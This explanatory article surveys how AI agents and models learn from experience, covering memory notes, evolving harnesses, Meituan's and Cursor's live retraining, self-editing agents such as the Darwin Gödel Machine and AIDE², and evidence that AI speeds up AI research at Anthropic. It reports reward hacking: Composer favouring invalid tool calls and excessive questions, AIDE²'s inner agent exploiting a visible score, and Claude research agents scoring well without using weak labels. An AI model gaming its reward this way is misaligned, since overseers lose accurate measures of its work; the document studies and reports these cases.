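Who writes the files matters as well. The Croatian trade magazine Mreža described another test, SkillsBench, in *AI agenti ne mogu sami naučiti nove trikove* ("AI agents can't teach themselves new tricks"). It reported that skills written by people helped, while agents that wrote their own did worse than agents without any skills. Both tests used models from early 2026 or before, so current models may choose and write skills better.

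An agent can even lose abilities when somebody else extends its harness. Salesforce's *EvoHarnessBench* adds tools, skills or specialist helper agents in stages, then repeats tasks the agent had already solved. In this part of the test, the agent carries no experience forward and its weights don't change, but it still fails some of the repeated tasks. The benchmark's worst score for retaining earlier abilities was −34.7%, in a case where helper agents were added. A bank that gives its agent a mortgage tool should therefore check that the agent can still cancel a card.

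### Practice at a business game

A test from the company Skyfall AI looks more like running a firm. In *Mini Amusement Parks (MAPs)* (Aroca-Ouellette, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025), the agent manages a simulated park and has to plan far ahead under uncertainty. In the paper's July 2026 revision, expert humans outperformed the agents by a factor of 11.4 at the easy level and 15.3 at the medium level. The researchers list learning from few examples among the agents' weaknesses.

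Later that month, the IT services company Cognizant reported much faster progress on the same game. Its *Self-Improving Agent Networks Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a group of agents whose harness evaluated each finished run, rewrote the agents' strategy documents, and dropped failed strategies. The reward rose from 12,121 in the first run to 483,019 in the seventh, with no change to the weights and no human help between runs.

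This is an impressive rise, and Cognizant says it put the system first among AI entries on the leaderboard. But the comparison covers only one series of seven runs, and a poor first run makes any later multiple look large. The game also suits this way of learning because the task repeats and every run gets an exact score. Chen, Huang and colleagues found that rewriting shared instructions became risky once the work changed, but the task in this game stayed the same.

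An agent doesn't necessarily learn by repeating a task. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest benchmark suggests AI struggles to learn from experience* reported little evidence that AI systems improved at *Earthborne Rangers*, a complex board game, by playing it repeatedly. In that test, an agent gets ten playthroughs and can carry details from one to the next only in its own notes. Cognizant instead built a separate program to judge the strategies and decide which to keep. That may explain part of the difference in results, though the games and models also differ.

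### Handing experience to a new model

Tablan and colleagues also tested whether one model can use another's notes. They froze the stores of notes that their two models had built from corrections and let each model read the other's. Mistral Large succeeded in 28.9% of attempts with Sonnet 5's notes, up from 17.0% with its own. Mistral Large, the weaker model, had learned some rules that Sonnet 5 lacked, and Sonnet 5's success rate also rose, from 24.8% to 31.4%, when it read Mistral Large's notes.

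For a firm, this is an advantage over fine-tuning, because changing the base model can make a fine-tuned model's adapter useless. But the test used the same 97 tasks, and the notes came from verified answers. The paper also cites earlier work in which one model's notes made another model perform worse than it did without memory, because the notes contained shortcuts that suited only the model that wrote them.

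A rewritten harness seems to transfer less well. In *Self-Improvement Memory Enables Continual Recursive Self-Improvement* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a Google team had AI agents improve a harness over ten rounds by proposing edits, testing them and choosing among the results. The team calls this loop "recursive", although the procedure for proposing and choosing edits stays fixed.

Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse with a harness that had evolved around Claude Opus 5.5 than with its own simple starting harness in all four fields the team tested. On office tasks, it scored 68.4 with the evolved harness and 73.9 with the simple one. One plausible reason is that changes to a harness often compensate for the tendencies of one model, while notes about a bank mostly hold facts about the bank.

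The team's remedy is to pass on the harness's history along with the harness. Their self-improvement memory records, for every accepted edit, the problem the edit addressed, the reasoning behind it, the tasks it was supposed to fix and the actual results. In one case, this helped with a check that stopped the agent from declaring a job finished too early. Without the record, the optimising agents treated the inherited check as their own work, tightened it, and twice had to repair jobs that could no longer finish. When they had the record, they kept the check and added conditions that the new tasks required.

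The strongest evidence comes from ten pairs of runs on coding tasks. Both runs in a pair started from the same harness, but only one had the memory. After ten more rounds, the average score had risen from 18.4 to 21.7 with the memory and to 19.3 without it, and the run with the memory scored higher in nine pairs. The benefit is fairly consistent but small. It reached 11.3 points on office tasks in the move from Opus to Gemini, but that figure comes from one run with the memory and one without.

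These gains are modest compared with what a new model can add. Yu and colleagues also carried a harness and its memory through four successive Gemini models on another set of coding tasks. With the plain starting harness, moving from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash raised the success rate from 17.8% to 70.2%. The inherited harness and memory added at most 6.6 points to any model's starting score. On the newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, optimising a fresh harness worked slightly better than continuing with the old one (95.6% against 94.8%). Firms therefore have reason to test their existing harness and memory against a fresh start each time they change models.

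Stored skills can also go out of date without being edited. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) lists changes to the tools they call as a cause, and also changes of model, because a new model may handle an ambiguous step differently and the final result alone may not reveal it. It would help the bank to keep the case and correction that produced each rule alongside it, so that an employee can retest the rule after the model, a tool or the card policy changes.

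## Can a firm keep retraining a live model on its own experience?

At least two companies retrained live models on their own experience in 2026. The food-delivery company Meituan put a customer-service model through five rounds of training on the model's own failed conversations, and the coding-software company Cursor updated a live model every few hours based on users' reactions. Both companies changed the model's weights, rather than having an agent keep notes. They controlled those weights and had plenty of live traffic to learn from, but neither let the model decide what counted as an improvement.

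### Meituan's starting point

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes the agent that handles complaints for Meituan's delivery service in Brazil, Hong Kong, Saudi Arabia and four other Gulf states. The agent looks up orders, pays refunds and passes some cases to staff. It originally ran on GPT-5.4, rented from OpenAI, which did the job well but was expensive and slow. Meituan wanted to replace GPT-5.4 with its own model, built on Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights.

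The team first trained Gemma to imitate the logs. It screened them for visible mistakes and fine-tuned Gemma on about 15,000 conversations that passed. The resulting model, V0, completed 93.0% of simulated cases, compared with 79.0% for the original Gemma. However, inspection found a confirmed mistake in 6.42% of V0's conversations, a higher rate than Gemma's (5.59%) or GPT-5.4's (4.60%). V0 had learned the company's procedures from the logs, but not how to avoid the mistakes that appeared only once it acted on its own. More logs wouldn't have solved this for long, because GPT-5.4 would stop producing them once Meituan retired it. The later rounds therefore trained the model on its own mistakes.

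### From a failed conversation to a training example

Each version serves part of the live traffic while GPT-5.4 serves the rest. A frontier model from outside Meituan inspects the new model's conversations around the clock. It first ranks them by how suspicious they look. For those it selects, it works out what the customer asked for, what the agent did and which rules applied, and an independent review then challenges that analysis. The inspecting model can't see which version of the agent was talking, because the version's reputation might otherwise bias its judgement. Some borderline and harmless-looking conversations also get the full inspection, to find new kinds of failure. If the evidence is incomplete, the case counts as inconclusive and isn't used to train the agent.

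In one confirmed failure, a customer in Saudi Arabia had paid for a dessert order that the shop never confirmed. The agent looked up an older order from a different shop and reported that the courier had delivered it. When the customer corrected it, the agent acknowledged the mistake but again showed a card with the old order. The customer confirmed the card anyway, and the conversation ended with a transfer to staff before anyone had checked the right order.

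The model may not have been to blame, because the tool that identifies the customer's order had also returned the wrong one. Meituan's system therefore looks for the cause of each confirmed failure before any training, a step Jiang and colleagues call attribution.

| Cause of the failure | What happens next |
|---|---|
| The model made a wrong decision with valid information and tools | The case becomes a training example |
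| The written policy or the prompt is wrong or ambiguous | Its owner revises it |
| A tool or the control code is faulty | Engineers repair the software |
| The inspection reached an unsupported verdict | The team discards the verdict and recalibrates the inspection |
| A server timed out or lost data | Engineers restore it, and the case says nothing about quality |

Without this step, the model could learn to work around a broken tool, and might then fail once someone repaired the tool. Where possible, the system replays the case and varies the model, the policy and the tools separately to see which change makes the failure disappear. If it can't isolate the cause, it keeps the label "unknown". The outside model also helps identify the cause, and its errors pass straight into training. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often it identifies the right cause, which is a serious gap in the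 evidence.

When the model is at fault, the system cuts the conversation at the first wrong decision, since a better agent would never have reached the later turns. The outside model proposes the smallest repair to that decision. It has access to how the conversation ended, but the repair may use only information the agent had at the time. For example, suppose a tool reported only "not picked up" and the agent told the customer that the kitchen was still preparing the food. The repair may remove that claim, but it may not add a delivery status that became available later. An independent check accepts the repair only if it corrects the fault, changes nothing else and follows the policy in force that day.

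Many failures are nearly identical, so the team limits how many of each kind it keeps. This also preserves some of the variety that models can lose when they train repeatedly on their own output (model collapse). The team had 280 examples left for the last round.

### Learning from a better-informed copy of the same model

A set of 280 examples is tiny for a model with 31 billion weights. Meituan's method for learning from so few is on-policy self-distillation. In this form of distillation, the teacher is a frozen copy of the student that has been told the answer:

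1. The student receives the conversation up to the wrong decision and writes a new reply.
2. The teacher receives the same conversation, together with the diagnosis, the policy and the verified repair.
3. At each token of the student's reply, the teacher states which tokens it would consider likely at that point.
4. The update moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

If p(v) is the probability the student gives to token v, and q(v) the teacher's, the loss at one position is

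ℓ = Σ q(v) · log(q(v) / p(v)),

where the sum covers the teacher's 32 most likely tokens, and any negative total counts as zero.

Suppose the bank's agent is replying to the customer with the lost wallet. Just before naming an action, the student assigns 30% to "cancel" and 70% to "freeze". The teacher, which was given the repair, assigns 90% to "cancel" and 10% to "freeze". The loss is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.7), or about 0.79, so the update pushes strongly towards "cancel". In the polite opening of the reply, the two copies mostly assign similar probabilities because the repair is irrelevant there. The loss is therefore close to zero, and the model's usual way of speaking doesn't change.

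Imitation would instead train the student on the exact text of the repair. If the repair began with "Certainly" and the student gave that word a 40% probability, the loss at that position would be 0.92, even though another opening would have been just as good. Much of the training would therefore go into copying the outside model's style.

Meituan tried the alternatives to self-distillation on the same examples, starting from the fourth-round model each time. Supervised fine-tuning made the model so unstable that it called tools without stopping, and Meituan rejected the method after a trial on a single case. Preference training, which taught the model to prefer each repair to the original mistake, produced a model that handed customers to staff in the first turn. It passed only 15.1% of simulated cases, compared with 94.1% after self-distillation. Yet its rate of confirmed mistakes was 1.88%,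 slightly better than the 1.97% of the model Meituan deployed, because it handed customers over before it had much chance to make mistakes.

Imitation had trained V0 without trouble on about fifty times as many examples, so these failures don't show that it never works. Jiang and colleagues report only one attempt with each alternative, and a more cautious setup might have succeeded. They ruled out reinforcement learning without testing it, because they had no suitable reward. Most customers never rate a conversation, and those who do may be rating the courier or the food.

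Cursor uses much the same idea for its coding model. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives the example of a long session in which the model calls a tool that doesn't exist. One bad call among hundreds hardly affects the reward for the whole session, so the model learns little from it. Alongside its normal reinforcement learning, Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and trains the model towards the probabilities it produces when given the hint.

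### The promotion gate

A new version first has to pass a test of 559 simulated cases. Each case has a simulated customer, who knows only what a real customer would have seen, and a simulated order system. A refund counts only if the agent executed it in that system, whatever the agent tells the customer. The inspection procedure then searches the same simulated conversations for mistakes that the final outcome might hide, such as a false statement or a reply in the wrong language. The gate combines the two results:

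S = ½ × [simulated accuracy + (100 − bad-case rate)]

A candidate's S must be at least as high as that of the version in service. The model that handed everybody to staff would have failed this test despite its low bad-case rate, because it scored 56.6 and the version before it scored 95.5. Cases from the training set are never used in the test. A candidate that passes then serves live customers alongside GPT-5.4, and a person must approve its promotion. The previous version stays available as a fallback.

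### Five rounds of retraining

| Version | In service from (2026) | Simulated cases passed | Confirmed bad cases | Combined score S | Satisfaction compared with GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V0 | 30 July | 93.0% | 6.42% | 93.29 | −4.6 points |
| V1 | 11 August | 93.1% | 4.35% | 94.39 | −8.0 |
| V2 | 18 August | 94.6% | 4.72% | 94.93 | −4.9 |
| V3 | 27 August | 95.3% | 4.47% | 95.42 | −3.1 |
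| V4 | 10 September | 95.2% | 4.11% | 95.53 | +0.3 |
| V5 | 5 October | 94.1% | 1.97% | 96.07 | +1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | | 96.8% | 4.60% | 96.10 | |

*Satisfaction is the share of customer ratings with four or five stars. Each version competed with GPT-5.4 during the same period.*

The clearest gain is in confirmed mistakes, which fell by more than two-thirds to less than half of GPT-5.4's rate. On a test of this size, that is a drop from about 36 bad conversations to 11, which is too large to be chance. Meituan chose V5 from four variants with slightly different loss functions, but even the worst of them had a rate of only 2.87%, so the choice explains little of the improvement. Simulated accuracy hardly changed. V5 passed about six more cases than V0, but it did worse than V3 and V4 and still scored below GPT-5.4.

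The same inspection procedure selects the mistakes for training and marks the test, so the model may partly have learned what this particular procedure flags. Jiang and colleagues have not yet compared the procedure's judgments with those of human annotators across the languages involved. The rate is also a lower bound, because it omits mistakes that the first screening misses.

Customer ratings are a more independent check, but there were few of them, especially early on. After the first round, Meituan's model fell further behind GPT-5.4, from 4.6 to 8.0 points, even though both test scores had improved. That may have been chance. Meituan still built V2 on V1, and the paper gives no satisfaction score in the live comparison that would stop a release. V4 and V5 did slightly better than GPT-5.4, but neither difference was statistically significant, so Jiang and colleagues are right to call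 this parity and not a win. The p-value for V5 (0.47) implies that its true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 3 points worse to 6 points better.

Engineers repaired the harness between model versions during the trial, so the trend across the table can't be credited to training alone. Jiang and colleagues argue that the comparison with GPT-5.4 remains fair because both models received every harness change at the same time. But that holds only if the changes helped both models equally. The live inspection covered only the new model's conversations, so some of the repairs presumably addressed failures found there and may have helped the new model more.

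When a business changes its policy, earlier training examples keep the old one, so that the model learns to follow whichever policy it receives. Nobody has yet measured whether this works, or whether the model forgets how to handle older policies, because the test uses only the latest one. The researchers also have not measured how closely their simulated customers resemble real ones.

The savings are easier to establish. V5's median reply time was 27.7% shorter than GPT-5.4's. Replacing GPT-5.4 completely lowers the serving cost per order by 70.5%, and replacing it for half the traffic lowers it by 35.8%. The cost figures leave out research, storage, network traffic and extra staff, and apparently the outside model's round-the-clock inspections too, so they don't show whether the whole loop saves money.

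### What the loop borrowed, and whether it is recursive

The new model supplied the conversations and acted as its own teacher, but a frontier model found the failures, judged their causes and wrote the repairs, while people fixed the other components and approved the releases. Meituan's repairs came from GPT-5.6-Sol, which is newer than GPT-5.4, the model Meituan was trying to replace. V5 therefore learned partly from a stronger model, though it never trained directly on that model's wording. Jiang and colleagues deliberately kept these tasks separate from the model being trained, because a model that diagnosed its own failures might reinforce its own errors. They did not test how much the loop would achieve without outside help.

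They call the process "recursive self-improvement" but classify it as bounded, with a human on the loop, using the scheme from the survey by Chen and colleagues. "Bounded" fits better than "recursive". People designed the procedure that changed the weights five times, and they chose its loss function. One part of the procedure does adjust itself, since the first screening receives each confirmed or rejected case as a new example. That might count as recursion under the looser definitions, but the outside model supplies those verdicts, and nobody has shown that a better customer-service model makes the next round of training more productive. The cycle did not speed up either, with intervals of 12, 7, 9, 14 and 25 days between versions.

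### Training on users' reactions

Cursor sells software in which programmers write code with AI. Its live training began with Tab, a small model that suggests the next edit as the user types. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example: an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the user accepts with probability p, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

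0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needed only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next update. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Multiplied together, these figures mean that users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had to dismiss far fewer.

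In March 2026, Cursor extended the method to Composer, its much larger coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version and turns the users' reactions into rewards. It then updates all the weights and runs tests to catch any serious loss of ability. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version.

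Updates work best on data produced by the current version of the model (on-policy data), because reactions to an older version are less useful for working out what the current one should do differently. Cursor keeps its data fresh by releasing a new version every few hours.

The company compared the trained model with its predecessor on live users (an A/B test) and reported three results:

| Measure | Change |
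|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

All three measures improved, but the first two changes are small. Jackson and colleagues also don't report how many users took part, how many cycles the gains required or how uncertain the figures are. The measures are good, because a programmer who keeps an edit has usually decided that the code is useful.

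Live training contributes only a small part of Composer's ability. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor took Kimi K2.5, an open model with about a trillion weights, trained it further on code, and then ran large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, and an engineer from its infrastructure supplier explained why live training can't replace the simulations. A simulated task can run 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows which decisions helped, but a real user makes a request only once. A failed simulation also wastes only computing time, whereas a failed live session annoys a customer, so a model has to be good before live training can begin.

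### Two cases of reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured score in a way that doesn't serve the purpose of the measure. Cursor found two examples in Composer.

Composer works by calling tools, for example to read a file. Cursor originally discarded sessions from the training data if the model had written an invalid call. On a task the model would probably fail, a real attempt was likely to bring a negative reward but an invalid call brought none, so training favoured invalid calls on hard tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping those sessions and counting them as failures.

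The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of the model's edits, so a bad edit lowered the score but a clarifying question did not. A question is often the right response to an unclear request. But the reward never made asking too many questions worse than making a risky edit, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

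Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking both more likely and easier to catch. It is more likely because each step between the user's reaction and the reward can introduce errors into the score. It is easier to catch because real users notice when they aren't getting help, whereas a model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score. The argument is only partly convincing. With the broken calls, users surely noticed that their task had failed, but Cursor's own software removed the evidence. Users also can't report faults they don't see, such as code that works today but is hard to maintain.

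SpaceX acquired Cursor in August, and Cursor's product became Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

### Live learning as a service

A firm without Cursor's engineers might prefer to buy this kind of training. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype of such a service. The firm changes one line of code to send its agent's requests to the service, which answers them like any other model. In the background, the service stores each conversation with a score, trains a LoRA adapter on random samples of the stored conversations, and loads the new adapter into the running model.

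In the test, an open model with 8 billion weights had to obey several complicated rules while another model, playing the user, tried to talk it into breaking them and adapted its attacks as training went on. Without any learning, the defending model kept to the rules in 27.2% of cases. Adding examples from earlier conversations to its input didn't help (24.1%). After training on 100 scenarios, the best version, which used self-distillation like Meituan's model, reached 75.2%, compared with 43.9% and 49.0% for two standard forms of reinforcement learning. The final score includes scenarios the model had already trained on, but the model also averaged 61.2% on scenarios it had not yet seen.

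The service learns so much from 100 scenarios by reusing each conversation for many updates, whereas Cursor relies on fresh data. With one of the reinforcement-learning methods, results improved as the service reused conversations for more updates, up to 25, but beyond that training became unstable.

This is promising, but far from a product that a bank could trust. The experiment used one small model, an automatic checker and no real customers. It compared the method with plain examples in the input, so it doesn't show that changing the weights works better than a well-kept memory. Most importantly, Fallah and colleagues describe no test that a new adapter must pass before it starts answering users, so if a batch of bad scores made the model worse, the next customer would get the worse model.

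### Feedback, speed and gates

| | Source of feedback | Time between versions | What a new version must pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meituan's CARE | Mistakes confirmed and repaired by an outside model | 1 to 4 weeks | Simulated cases, inspection, live comparison and human approval |
| Cursor's Composer | Users' reactions to the agent's work | As little as 5 hours | Automatic tests for lost abilities |
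| CLaaS | Scores from an automatic checker | Continuous | No test described |

Cursor could retrain its model quickly because its feedback was plentiful, inexpensive and closely tied to quality. Its many programmers react to an edit within about an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks, though each reaction will then concern a finished piece of work.

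The bank's position is closer to Meituan's. Customer ratings could teach its agent to freeze the lost card, so someone has to check the conversation against the card rules to judge it reliably, which takes longer and produces fewer examples. A fast release schedule would also leave little time for a live comparison. Meituan collected ratings from seven regions for ten days and still couldn't tell whether V5 was better or worse than GPT-5.4. A bank with less traffic would have to wait longer.

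A bank that rents its model's weights can't run this kind of training on its own, but it can copy the part of Meituan's loop that comes before training. It could inspect conversations, separate the model's mistakes from problems caused by faulty tools and unclear policies, and have those tools and policies fixed. For the model's own mistakes, it could store each verified fix as a note.

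## Does AI already improve the process that makes AI better?

AI already does much of the work of building new AI. At Anthropic, this has probably made progress considerably faster, perhaps twice as fast, but nobody has yet shown that the speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Each claim needs its own evidence. AI could write all of a developer's code without speeding up progress if the researchers were mostly waiting for something else. And if AI doubled the pace once, progress could continue at that pace for years without getting any faster.

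### Systems that rewrite their own method

Meituan's five rounds of training changed the model but left the training method as people had designed it. In 2025, Jeff Clune and colleagues presented a coding agent that edits its own program, the Darwin Gödel Machine. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine may change itself only after proving that the change will help, whereas this one tries the change and looks at the result. It starts with an archive that holds a single agent, then repeats four steps:

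1. The system picks a parent from the archive, usually one that scores well and has few descendants.
2. A language model reads the records of tasks the parent failed and proposes a change to the parent's code, such as a better tool for editing files.
3. The parent makes the change in a copy of itself.
4. The copy attempts a set of programming tasks. If it still works, it joins the archive with its score, even if its parent scored higher.

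*Darwin Gödel Machine: Open-Ended Evolution of Self-Improving Agents* describes a coding agent that edits its own code and saves the modified copies in an archive. The agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a test built from real bug reports, rose from 20% to 50%. The underlying model's weights never changed, so all the gains came from the harness, the code that gives the model its tools and manages its work. Weaker copies stay in the archive because a change that doesn't help at once may help a later descendant.

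Editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so an agent that programs better should also be better at improving itself. The team tested this with a version in which the original agent made all the edits, and that version improved less. This is evidence of recursion on a small scale, though people wrote the rules for choosing parents and testing copies, which stayed fixed. SWE-bench also somewhat overstates how well coding agents program. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in its *Notes* that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the benchmark's tests.

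Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves other programs instead of its own code. People supply a program and an evaluator that scores it. Gemini models propose edits, the evaluator runs each new version, and the best versions go into the prompts for later proposals. AlphaEvolve sped up one piece of Gemini's training code by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. An AI system therefore sped up the production of its own successor, but only slightly.

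A more recent system, AIDE² from Weco AI, builds on the company's research agent, AIDE, which writes candidate machine-learning programs, runs them and refines the promising ones. In AIDE², an outer agent rewrites AIDE and chooses among the versions under a fixed evaluation budget, according to a profile by AI Engineer. The newsletter issue *Welcome to July 15, 2026* (theinnermostloop, 2026) reports that the outer agent went through seven versions in eight days without human help. The result beat what people had achieved in two years of tuning AIDE by hand.

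The outer agent scored each version on a measure hidden from the inner agent, so cheating on the visible score didn't help the inner agent, and its rate of reward hacking fell from 63% to 34%. Weco calls the process recursive self-improvement. In the notation used for the bank's monthly fine-tuning, AIDE² changes f, the procedure that produces better programs, but not R, which here is the outer agent.

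Most systems of this kind depend on automatic checks that are easy to run. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system called MetaRSI, also examines 45 others. Of these, 31 (69%) improve against a target that a machine can check, such as a test suite, an answer key or a numerical score. The paper also counts 55 improvement loops across 22 fields. All but two are in fields where running a program, simulating an outcome or reproducing a published result can show whether the work is good. Models score about as well on knowledge tests in economics, clinical decisions, law, history and philosophy as they do in fields that have such loops, but in those five fields only an expert can judge the work.

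Tan, Sun and colleagues add that the part that proposes improvements is almost always a fixed program, so the method of improvement stays the same as the system gets better. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes how agents that edit their own code also slow down or stall once they have learned everything a fixed test can measure, and presents a method meant to avoid this.

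A computer can check some results of AI research, such as whether new training code runs faster, but it can't easily check whether a research question was worth asking.

### How much of the work AI does

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. These figures count only lines that went into production. Anthropic's leaders put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experimental code. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Infobae reported that the company's October securities filing put the multiple at more than 45 for the third quarter.

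These multiples measure the quantity of code, and Anthropic acknowledges that even the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Many of its staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. The extra code also meant that people could no longer review it as fast as Claude produced it.

In September, Anthropic published an estimate of how much work Claude does, as opposed to how much code it writes. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the figure, which the research group Epoch AI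 developed:

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| AL0 | People, without any AI |
| AL3 | AI does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises |
| AL5 | AI finds the problem, decides what to do, builds and tests a solution and puts it into use without people |

More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of it was at AL5.

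An incident in *When AI builds itself* shows what it might look like for AI to lead. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Claude did in about two hours what would have taken a person two or three days, although it was a person who had noticed the problem and decided that it mattered.

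Anthropic's own models rated the level of each piece of work, using Slack messages and other internal records. The ratings may therefore undercount work that leaves few written traces, such as thinking about what to study next. Even so, the models' rating method can't explain the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months unless the way they rated work changed a great deal in that time.

Other companies have released less. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes that AI made "meaningful design contributions" to the company's most recent models. OpenAI is also working to build an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The start-up Recursive signed a $410 million agreement in July to run its automated research system on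 Amazon's computers (Amazon, 2026). There is no longer any serious doubt that AI helps to build AI, at least at the companies that publish figures.

### Two tests of research work

Anthropic gives each model it releases the same exercise. Claude has to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, measures the time and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

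The size of such a speedup depends on how wasteful the original code was, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a real-world gain in training speed. Gains were much smaller in a similar test on better code. The test used the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The two best results came from GPT-5.5, which made it about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5% faster.

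METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for every 1% of additional speed, so $10,000 would buy roughly 4% from human volunteers. That estimate is very uncertain, and newer models may well do better. Still, the two tests suggest that AI is extremely good at removing obvious waste and much worse at finding improvements where many experts have already looked for them. The code at a leading developer is probably somewhere between these two cases.

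Anthropic's other test gave Claude a whole research project. The question was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The strong model learns from the weak model's labels, some of which are wrong. Researchers then measure how much of the possible gain it achieves:

share of the gap recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

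The floor is the weak model's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would mean a score of 64.6%, and recovering 97% would mean 79.4%.

Two researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared their findings with one another, recovered 97%. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing. If each researcher worked a normal 40-hour week, the agents had about ten times as many working hours, so the comparison is uneven. But the ability to run agents in parallel is itself an advantage for a company.

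The more serious caveat is that people chose the question and wrote the scoring rule. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked and see the score each time, which made reward hacking easier, according to Anthropic's technical account of the project. On mathematics and coding, the agents found ways to get good results without using the weak model's labels, which defeated the purpose. The researchers therefore used data on which chat replies people preferred for the main experiment, because it was harder to exploit. The winning method also did not transfer cleanly to models as large as those Anthropic sells.

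### Does the help make progress faster?

People who use AI in their work usually believe that it makes them much faster. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. By the autumn, users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. Respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI doubled the value of their work, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

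The staff may have been thinking of an experiment that their organisation ran in spring 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked through 246 of their own tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* reports that they took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster. AI tools have improved enormously since then, so the 19% figure no longer applies. But the gap between the speedup they believed in and the slowdown that was measured is still a reason to distrust a figure like 12.

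Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to infer the effect from the eightfold increase in code. Coding is only part of research, so eight times the code doesn't mean eight times the research. A simple economic formula illustrates the reasoning. Suppose that research output is

output = (code)^a × (other work)^(1−a),

where a expresses how much code matters. If code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^a, which is 2 when a is one-third. Kwa compared several standard models and found more than a doubling in all of them, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. This assumption is doubtful when code costs almost nothing to write, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

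The best evidence comes from inside Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks there, from mid-August to late October 2026, and saw test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing and staff, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. METR analysed the scores in several ways, and an outside critic has since read them differently:

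| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would not surprise it) |
| Anthropic's models on the combined index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Other developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Toby Ord's reading, with Mythos as a one-off jump | 1.4 times |

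The first two rows come from METR's findings, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and the next two from Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The last row is an objection by the philosopher Toby Ord. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez calls it the strongest she has seen. Ord points out that Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and that such runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability. METR suggests that Anthropic's speed-up may look smaller when compared with other developers' models because the company was catching up with them, or because its models were less closely tuned to the benchmarks than theirs.

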